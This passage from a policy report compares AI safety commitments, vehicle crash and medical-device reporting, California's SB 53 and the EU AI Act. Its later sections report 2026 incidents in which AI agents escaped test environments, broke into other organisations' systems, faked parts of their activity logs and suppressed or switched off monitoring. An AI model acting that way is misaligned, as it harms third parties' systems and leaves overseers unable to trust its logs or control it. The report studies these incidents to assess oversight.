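Desai points out that the accord does not specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise through audits of very different quality. An audit firm could also audit controls it had helped to design. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would gain from stricter qualifications. But Kumari also found in *US AI accord* that the text names no common auditor or testing method, which leaves the companies to work out standards in regular meetings.

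Those meetings carry a legal risk. According to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development, and competitors who write shared standards may face more suits. The companies could reduce the risk by adopting the October practices, which federal agencies wrote and anyone can read. The practices also recommend external auditors and give them much more to check than the accord does.

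These are all the dates the companies agreed on 3 December, as CNA reported them:

| Commitment | Date | Who would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Announce a process for carrying out internal controls | 31 December 2026 | Internal team and external auditor |
| Form the internal team and hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 | Board committee |
| Have minimum standards for internal controls | 31 January 2027 | Internal team and external auditor |
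| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Nobody named |

The companies say only that they "will aim" to hold the board meeting on time. None of the deadlines has passed as of early December, so it is too early to tell whether the companies will meet them. Officials discussed progress with the companies at the December meeting, but there seems to be no public inspection, published audit or penalty to enforce the deadlines.

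Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. According to the accord, it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time. For now, each company's auditors and internal teams report to a committee of its own board. The commitments do not require companies to name their auditors or publish the findings, so in February 2027 outsiders may not be able to tell which companies kept their promises.

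## What crash and device reports show about mandatory reporting

No federal reporting requirement for frontier models lasted long enough to leave a public record of its effects. Makers of automated vehicles and medical devices, including devices that use AI, have reported to federal agencies for years, and the agencies publish much of what they receive. Outsiders can therefore see what companies reported, what they left out and what officials did next.

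### The crash-reporting order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls. It issued its Standing General Order on 29 June 2021 and served it on 108 companies, including carmakers, robotics firms and ride-hailing companies, according to Inside Global Tech (2021).

The order covers two kinds of technology. An *automated driving system*, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving in at least some conditions. A *Level 2* driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human has to keep watching the road.

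A company must report certain crashes on public roads if its driving software was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. The 30 seconds allow for the handover between computer and driver, so a company cannot avoid a report because its software switched off a second before impact. The reporting deadline starts to run when the company receives any notice of a crash, including a customer complaint, a lawsuit or a news story, even if it has not verified the notice.

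NHTSA has amended the order three times:

| Version | Serious crashes | Other crashes, automated driving only |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Within one day, with an update after ten | Monthly |
| August 2021 | No change in substance | No change in substance |
| May 2023 | Within one day, with an update after ten; five days if the only trigger was an air bag or a tow-away | Monthly |
| June 2025 | Within five days | Monthly, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the vehicle hit something or was the only one involved |

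NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a serious crash as one that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag or involves a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving, a tow-away also counts. Nobody has to report it any more if a delivery van scrapes a parked robotaxi and does $400 of damage, but the robotaxi's operator has to report it if the robotaxi scrapes the van.

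NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain why the agency extended the reporting deadline from one day to five. The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after the worst crashes. NHTSA also dropped the requirement that companies file a regular report even when they had nothing to report, which BIS had wanted for AI developers.

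The agency expects 110 companies to spend a total of about 19,200 hours a year on the order, or about 175 hours each. That is roughly half of what BIS's estimate implied for an AI developer. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

The order has a much firmer legal basis than the AI survey. A vehicle safety statute lets NHTSA require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions", whereas BIS had to stretch a law about industrial capacity. The order also survived the change of government that ended Biden's AI reporting duty. Some speculated in early 2025 that NHTSA would repeal it, but the agency eased it instead, as Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes. The current version runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation.

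### What the crash reports led to

By NHTSA's first data release in 2022, companies had reported 367 crashes involving driver assistance over about nine months, 273 of them in Teslas, according to the Boston television station WHDH. They had also reported 130 crashes involving automated driving systems, 62 of them Waymo's.

In the NHTSA analysis *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) counted 1,493 separate crashes involving automated driving from July 2021 to June 2025. Those involving cars and other light vehicles rose from 148 in 2022 to 495 in 2024, and reached 434 in the first half of 2025. The automated vehicle was stopped in about 60% of the crashes with the system engaged. It was the vehicle in front in 97% of the 446 rear-end crashes.

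Reports from driver-assistance systems have "informed numerous NHTSA investigations", according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). The notice does not list them, but some can be traced. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after four reports under the order described crashes in sun glare, fog or dust while the company's Full Self-Driving software was on. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. A year later NHTSA opened another investigation, into Teslas that ran red lights, citing six reports under the order as well as customer complaints.

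In May 2024 NHTSA began investigating 22 incidents involving Waymo vehicles, 17 of them collisions, which Waymo had to report under the order. Several vehicles had hit gates or chains. A year later Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles, whose software it had already updated, because of such collisions. The order probably helped officials notice the pattern early, since few people would complain to a federal agency about a robotaxi hitting a parking-lot chain. But Waymo knew about the collisions and might have fixed the software without the order.

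### Tesla's Autopilot recall

On 12 December 2023 Tesla agreed to recall about two million vehicles, nearly all it had sold in the United States, because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers paying attention. The remedy was a software update with more warnings. Judging by the dates, the crash-reporting order played a smaller role in the recall than people sometimes claim.

NHTSA opened the investigation in August 2021, six weeks after issuing the order. It was responding to 11 crashes since January 2018 in which Teslas had hit vehicles at emergency scenes, nearly all of them before the order. The reports therefore did not start the investigation, although they may have enlarged it. When NHTSA closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part. There seems to be no public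 count of how many of the 956 NHTSA first learned about through the order.

NHTSA's other powers explain the outcome better. The agency could demand data from Tesla, test the cars itself, and order a recall if it found a defect. Although Tesla said it disagreed with the agency's analysis, it recalled the cars.

It is less clear that the recall made driving safer. Cars with the update were still crashing, so NHTSA opened a new inquiry on the day it closed the old one and soon listed 20 such crashes. A continuing duty to report lets officials check whether a remedy worked without waiting for complaints.

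### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car braked but hit her, and she fell underneath it. It stopped, then drove on, dragging her about 20 feet.

According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, on 3 October Cruise gave the agency a video of the whole incident, then filed its one-day report, which left out the dragging. Its ten-day report, filed on 11 October, also left it out. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November, a month after the crash. NHTSA said in its announcement that it discovered the omission by watching the video, which it had asked Cruise to provide.

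The written reports therefore met their deadlines but failed to inform officials of what had happened. Officials learned the truth because they could ask for the underlying evidence, which a car's cameras had recorded.

California acted fastest. On 24 October, its Department of Motor Vehicles stopped Cruise from running cars without drivers, saying that the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then suspended its driverless service nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, according to Newsday. Its chief executive resigned in November, and Cruise cut about a quarter of its staff in December.

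In September 2024, almost a year after the crash, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. The two incomplete reports went uncorrected for 31 and 23 days, which comes to about $1.5 million at the maximum daily rate in the 2025 order. The rate was slightly lower in 2023. NHTSA therefore seems to have charged about the legal maximum for those two reports, although the settlement also covered every other report Cruise had filed. In November 2024, in a separate agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

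These sums are tiny beside the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise. The other terms of the settlement were more demanding. Cruise reviewed its past reports and corrected four more. It had to explain how it would report properly, meet NHTSA every 90 days, and report regularly on its software updates, traffic violations, miles driven in each zip code, and the safety benchmarks it used to decide whether to expand. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business less than three months later, citing the cost and the competition, so these terms had little time to change anything.

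Losing its permit damaged Cruise far more than the fines did. Other companies could reasonably conclude that an incomplete report may lose them the trust of every regulator they depend on. Nobody outside the companies knows whether this has led them to report more fully, because outsiders don't have the evidence to compare with the reports.

### Reports of harm from AI medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected reports of harm from medical devices for decades. A manufacturer must report within 30 days of learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. If the company has to act quickly to prevent serious harm, the deadline is five working days. Hospitals have their own reporting duties, and patients and doctors may report voluntarily. The FDA publishes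 the reports in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database.

The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, and very few concern AI. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 reports for the 823 AI devices the FDA cleared from 2010 to 2023. A handful of products accounted for almost all of the reports, so most of the devices had none. A device with no reports may be safe, its users may not notice its mistakes, or few hospitals may have bought it.

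Reports often leave out information an investigator would need. Biden's 2023 executive order called for a programme to track AI errors in health care. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues tested whether existing reports could support such a programme. They read 429 reports on AI devices. The AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 of them (25%), and another 148 (34%) had too little information to tell.

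*More than algorithms* (Lyell et al., 2023) classified 266 medical device reports from 2015 to 2021. It attributed 82% to problems with the data going into the device, such as a poor-quality scan, and found that patients were harmed in 16%. User mistakes caused 7% of the events but were about four times as likely to harm someone. These findings could help manufacturers, but they cover only events that somebody noticed and reported.

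The reporting rules work better for a broken pump than for a statistical model. Suppose software that looks for bleeding in brain scans is designed to catch 95% of cases. When it misses one, it may be working as its maker promised, and the hospital may never learn that the software contributed to a late diagnosis. If the software gradually gets worse because a hospital buys a new scanner, no single case looks like a malfunction. Babic and colleagues argue that the FDA should collect information on this kind of decline, which its current reporting form was not designed to capture.

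*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices and found that 60 of them had been recalled a total of 182 times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's authorisation. The study did not establish how many of the recalls began with a report in MAUDE.

### What the counts cannot show

Neither system records how much people use the product. NHTSA does not ask for the number of vehicles or the miles they drive, and the FDA does not ask how many patients a device has treated. The FDA warns against using its database to calculate rates of harm.

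Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin shows why crash counts are hard to interpret without mileage. In 2025 Tesla had reported four crashes there, and separately told investors that the cars had driven about 250,000 miles, according to TechSpot. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers on the same streets have five comparable crashes per million miles. They would average 1.25 crashes over 250,000 miles, so the robotaxis' crash rate would be about three times as high. If the fleet had instead driven two million miles, human drivers would average ten crashes over that distance, and the robotaxis' rate would be less than half the human rate.

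Chance alone would not easily explain either result. Drivers who crashed at the assumed human rate would have four or more crashes in 250,000 miles about 4% of the time, and four or fewer in two million miles about 3% of the time. The four reports would look the same in both cases.

Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they detect. A robotaxi operator has sensors on every car and usually learns of a crash at once. The maker of a privately owned car may never hear of one unless the owner complains, as NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* acknowledges. Tesla's cars send crash data back to the company, which helps explain its large share of the 2022 reports. But NHTSA found in its Autopilot investigation that Tesla mostly heard about crashes severe enough to fire an air bag or tighten a seat belt. Only 18% of crashes reported to the police set off an air bag. Closer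 monitoring therefore makes a company's product appear more dangerous, which gives companies a reason to monitor less.

Duplicate reports inflate the crash counts, because until 2025 a car's maker, its operator and the developer of its software might each have had to report the same crash. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, had to remove hundreds of redundant records before it could compare robotaxis with human drivers, according to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. The running total in Craft Law Firm's *Autonomous Vehicle Accidents*, 5,202 reported accidents by 17 November 2025, is hard to interpret for the same reason.

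Companies may ask NHTSA not to publish the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, or the written account of what happened. Tesla had withheld the account from the public in all 18 of its automated-driving reports, while Waymo's accounts often ran to more than 200 words, according to the car-news site Torque News. NHTSA can read the full text, but the public cannot learn from Tesla's reports what its cars did wrong.

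Some harms also fall outside the definition of a crash. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police, firefighters and ambulances. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance for three minutes may endanger a patient without touching anything, so its operator would not have to report it under the order.

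NHTSA considered several of these complaints in 2026 and made no changes. It declined to require mileage, near-misses or independent checks of the reports, saying these would burden companies or delay reporting. It described the order as an early-warning system that was never designed for comparing companies, and noted that it can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation. That is a fair answer for an agency looking for defects, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether automated cars are getting safer.

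### When reporting changed what companies did

The vehicle and device systems share several features that Biden's AI duty mostly lacked:

| Feature | Crash reports | Device reports | Frontier models, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined event | A crash with listed consequences | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | None; companies reported plans, protections and test results |
| Deadline | Five days, or monthly | 30 days, or five working days if urgent | One survey; quarterly dates in a draft rule |
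| Published data | Yes, with some redactions | Yes, with some redactions | No |
| Power to demand more evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes, with no known use |
| Power to order a recall | Yes | Yes | No |

Officials' power to take a product out of use seems to have mattered most. Tesla recalled two million cars despite disputing the findings, and Cruise stopped its service after a state withdrew its permission to operate. Filing a report did not by itself make either company change course. The reports mattered because officials could follow them up, by asking for Cruise's video or examining several Tesla crashes together.

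Mandatory reporting also depends on a clear definition of the event. Engineers rarely need to debate whether a car hit something, and crash reports to NHTSA have led directly to investigations. The FDA has similar powers and much longer experience, but a third of the AI device reports that Handley and colleagues read contained too little information to be useful. This is probably partly because cars record their own crashes, while few medical devices record their own mistakes.

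A very short deadline seems to matter less. Cruise met the one-day deadline with a misleading report, and NHTSA dropped one-day reporting because it often could not act that quickly. But reports still have to arrive before the evidence is lost. A company may delete an AI agent's logs within weeks, so BIS's quarterly reporting cycle would often have been too slow.

Publication let outsiders check the numbers, find the duplicates and point out that Tesla was withholding its accounts of crashes. It probably also helps keep companies honest, although this effect is hard to separate from that of the fines. The Insurance Institute found that companies are more likely than ordinary drivers to report every qualifying crash, because breaking the rules is risky for their business. BIS could not have published the answers to its AI survey in the same way, because the Defense Production Act kept them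 confidential. A report on an AI system might also describe a weakness that attackers could use before it was fixed. NHTSA makes everything public except a few fields that a company must justify withholding. That method could be adapted for AI by delaying publication until the flaw is fixed.

Federal policy on frontier models now has some of these features, but they are not connected. The October 2026 guidance defines a "control incident" almost as concretely as NHTSA defines a crash, but reporting is voluntary. The export rules that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June require no incident reports. If Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, were under a duty like the one NHTSA imposes when its agent logged into a customer's server, the company would have five days to report the break-in. Officials could then demand the agent's logs, and other developers could read a public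 account of how the agent got out.

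## What binding laws in California and the European Union add

Crash reports show what a reporting duty can do after years of use, but a crash is easier to define than a dangerous ability, and carmakers do not train frontier models. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and the European Union's AI Act are closer comparisons because, like President Biden's order, they use a training-compute threshold and bind much the same few developers. The federal duty ended when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect that August, and California's law followed on 1 January 2026.

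No president can revoke either law by executive order, so developers have had good reason to build permanent compliance teams. If binding rules change developers' behaviour more than federal requests do, some evidence of this should have appeared by the end of 2026.

### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. A year earlier, he vetoed a stronger bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, which would have required developers to hire outside auditors every year and keep a way to shut down their models, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

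SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* explains that the heavier duties apply only to *large* developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, including affiliates, in the previous calendar year. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer whose run took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, had revenue of $300 million. It would have to publish a short transparency report with each new model and tell the state about critical incidents, but it would not have to publish a safety framework. SB 53 would not apply to its rival Osier, whose run took 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

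SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework. The framework has to explain how the company decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of models it uses only in-house. If the company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. The law sets no minimum standard for any of this, so a company could comply by following a framework that commits it to very little.

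Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They do this every three months, or at another reasonable interval they choose, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The California Legislature defined a critical safety incident as any of the following:

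- somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines much as the FRONTIER Act does, comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

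Legislators narrowed the bill with amendments. According to California Assembly staff, the amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and moved the assessments of internal use out of public view.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 also follows California's model, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study published in November.

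### What developers published and what the state has done

Most companies that SB 53 covers had published a safety framework before the law existed, so the law's main contribution was to let courts punish companies for breaking their own rules.

That may also have encouraged companies to promise less. In December 2025 Anthropic published the compliance framework that Nathan Calvin criticised for not binding the company on internal use, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Anthropic had a legal reason to be cautious, because breaking a promise in the framework could cost it up to $1 million, while breaking one in the voluntary policy would mostly damage its reputation. The law requires a company to describe how it handles internal use, but the description can be vague.

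SB 53 should have had its most visible effect on when developers publish system cards. Developers already published a card with most major models, and a card counts as the transparency report the law requires if it contains the required items. But in 2025 Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after first offering the model, and xAI published Grok 4's about six weeks after release. Since January 2026, such a delay has been illegal for models above the threshold. Nobody seems to have counted late cards before and after that date, though doing so would be fairly easy.

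The earliest public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group said the framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied. The dispute was over how to read one sentence in the framework, which OpenAI wrote and could revise. The attorney general has brought no publicly known case under SB 53, including over this accusation.

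The state has released no incident data either. Cal OES must publish an anonymised summary every year, starting in 2027. CalMatters (2025) found that the reports themselves are exempt from public-records requests, though legislators and the governor can receive them, possibly with trade secrets removed.

At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. Developers had already published frameworks and system cards, so she was presumably referring to the reports that go to the state.

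### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". That threshold is a tenth of California's, so the Act would cover Osier as well as Larkfield. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Larkfield would cross it on the sixth day of its 70-day run, and would know that long before the run started. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than its training compute would indicate, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

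Developers of such models must red-team them and run other tests, reduce the systemic risks they find, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Developers of general-purpose models of any size must publish a summary of their training data.

The Act gives little detail on how to do these things, so the Commission had independent experts draft a *Code of Practice*, which it published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the law. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty. Signatories to the safety and security chapter give the Commission a safety framework and a report on each model before release. They also accept deadlines for reporting incidents, including five days for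 a serious cybersecurity breach.

xAI provides the best-timed example of a change in a company's documents. It had published a draft framework in February 2025 and then missed its own deadline for finishing it. On 20 August, 18 days after the EU duties began, it published a final framework and the overdue card for Grok 4. The law is a plausible cause, but researchers at rival companies had publicly criticised xAI that July for releasing Grok 4 without a card, and embarrassment may have been enough.

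The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) notes. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €2 billion in revenue could owe €60 million. The Commission showed in another field that it will use such powers when it fined Google €890 million in July under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large online platforms.

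| | California, SB 53 | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations, open to rebuttal |
| Notice that a model is coming | None | Within two weeks of crossing the line or expecting to |
| Safety framework | Public | Given to the Commission, under the Code |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | "Without undue delay"; from two to 15 days under the Code |
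| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
| Power over a release | None | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall |

The Commission first used its powers within a month of getting them. It sent the first requests for information on 24 August according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In some requests, it asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had published no adequate summary of their training data and had not been talking to it informally.

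The 30 companies' replies will be a fair test of whether, for binding rules in general, enforcement matters more than the duty itself. The duty had already applied to newly released models for a year and its wording had not changed, so the new element was the Commission's attention in August 2026. The Commission has not announced how many of the companies have since complied.

The Commission also plans to test models itself. According to etailment, it is building secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. If it succeeds, Europe will have a testing body that can insist on access, which the United States lacks.

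### The incidents of summer 2026

In 2026, AI agents from several companies got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. Incident-reporting laws are meant to reveal this sort of event.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When officials heard | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents took over a German website | May | Unclear | Unclear | September, through Reuters |
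| OpenAI agent accessed an Australian Medicare portal | June | Unclear | About 84 days later | By 19 October |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | 20 July | Date not public | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic models accessed three organisations | From April | Late July | Unclear | 30 July |

Hugging Face found the intrusion, stopped it and announced it before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the company's own discovery to 20 July, and OpenAI made its announcement the next day. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI said it was in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but the date of that contact does not seem to be public.

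Cal OES decided that SB 53 did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured, and nothing suggests that the damage came near $1 billion, the level that would count as catastrophic.

SB 53 excludes some evaluations from reporting, but only for the fourth kind of incident, a model deceiving its developer, and only when the test was designed to bring out the deception. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. According to Mission Local, the agents also faked parts of their activity logs, which looks much like deceiving the people who were supposed to be monitoring them. A lawyer could therefore have argued that OpenAI owed a report, but would have had to show that the behaviour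 materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Cal OES evidently disagreed, and a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The duty would not have brought the news out sooner if it had applied. Fifteen days from 20 July is 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Hugging Face had already publicly reported a break-in, so OpenAI was unlikely to keep its part secret for long.

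The Medicare portal is a better test, because the victim had not announced anything. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, describes it as a government portal for health statistics. OpenAI seems to have told Australia 84 days after the access in June, which would be between 24 August and 22 September. The public knew by 19 October, when Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentioned it, and possibly earlier. Nobody was hurt, so SB 53 again required nothing. The AI Act offers an even weaker basis, because the victim was in Australia, outside the European market.

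A 15-day deadline might not have helped Australia even if the law had covered the incident. The deadline runs from discovery, and OpenAI has not published when it discovered the access. Under any rule of this kind, a company that does not look for incidents can report one long after it happened and still comply.

In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company had opposed Wiener's earlier bill, which was vetoed. Wiener says that bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He had an interest in saying so, as the bill's author and a candidate for Congress, but the bill did require yearly outside audits, which might at least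 have tested OpenAI's containment before July.

One later episode fits SB 53's definition better than any of the summer's attacks. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This was ordinary use, not a test designed to bring out deception. If the agents actually interfered with monitoring, and this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, OpenAI had to report it to Cal OES within 15 days. These reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

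### Whether the AI Act reaches a test that escapes

European officials took more interest in the attacks than Cal OES did. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, summarising Euronews, reports that the Commission's AI Office decided that the accounts OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. It is unclear whether these were among the August requests or came later.

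Lawyers doubt that the Act applies, as Constantin (2026) also notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, and both companies' agents were being tested. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act can apply when a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

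The official's reading has some merit because OpenAI's agents acted on a real company's servers, whatever OpenAI intended. According to KQED, the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, the day the recorded activity began. The exemption is harder to claim for a model already on sale, although OpenAI said later that an unreleased research model did most of the work. The German website would be the simplest case geographically because the victim was clearly in the EU.

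OpenAI's duties under the Act were already in force in July, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August. So far it has asked questions and found no breach. According to Mätzler, its letters were titled "Simple request for information", which EU procedure distinguishes from a formal decision that compels an answer. For some AI products, a company can legally ignore a simple request but risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. The public does not know which form the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic took.

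### California's lawsuit

California eventually acted on the Hugging Face attack, using much older laws rather than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition, mainly by misleading the public about how safely it tests its models, and created a public nuisance through testing that endangered everyone connected to the internet.

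California Attorney General Bonta says in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by then, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. On those figures, the public had heard of at most about a third of the incidents, though a loss of control need not be an attack on anyone, and OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. Bonta got the larger number through an investigation backed by subpoenas, not through a reporting law. Similarly, NHTSA learned what Cruise had left out of its crash reports by asking for the video.

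Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. He says it answered his subpoenas with redacted copies of a few dozen messages and material that was already public. OpenAI says it has briefed his office several times. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the company said the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

The possible fines are small. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* puts them at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half of one maximum penalty under SB 53. A court could count differently, for example by treating every misleading statement as a violation. Bonta is also asking the court to order changes in how OpenAI tests models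 and to take away its profits from the conduct, and those orders would hurt the company much more than the fines.

Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that the case could also produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand the other's documents. A settlement before trial could keep much of that information private. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating the industry, and 15 other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records on the Hugging Face attack. No court has yet ruled on any of Bonta's claims.

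### Binding duties compared with federal requests

So far, the two laws have produced no more observable change in AI models than federal requests have. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent and held back GPT-5.6 when the government asked, though it had no legal duty to do either. There is no public record of a developer changing a safeguard, a training run or a release date because of SB 53 or the AI Act.

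The laws have mainly changed what developers document. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California, and xAI finished its framework soon after the EU duties began. Developers can no longer quietly drop a published framework or release a large model in California without a report. These changes help outsiders hold companies to their commitments, but nobody has shown that they made a model safer.

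Comparing these laws with CAISI's testing is unfair to the laws. When CAISI's staff attack a model successfully, they find a specific flaw, and the company can take credit for fixing it. Under SB 53 and the Code of Practice, developers mostly submit descriptions and incident reports, which stay with officials. A developer that tightened a safeguard while preparing a confidential summary for Cal OES would have little reason to tell anyone. The difference in results may therefore come from using testing rather than paperwork, and have little to do with whether the measure is binding. A direct comparison would need a compulsory government test of a frontier model, and no government has yet run one.

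The laws are also new. SB 53 has applied for eleven months and the Commission has had its powers for four, whereas NHTSA took two and a half years to get from its crash-reporting order to Tesla's Autopilot recall. The same few developers were also subject to all these measures at once. OpenAI had a testing agreement with CAISI, duties under SB 53, the EU's Code to follow and a very public embarrassment to recover from, so any change it made in autumn 2026 could have come from any of them.

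Federal requests may have worked partly because of compulsion, since the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages.

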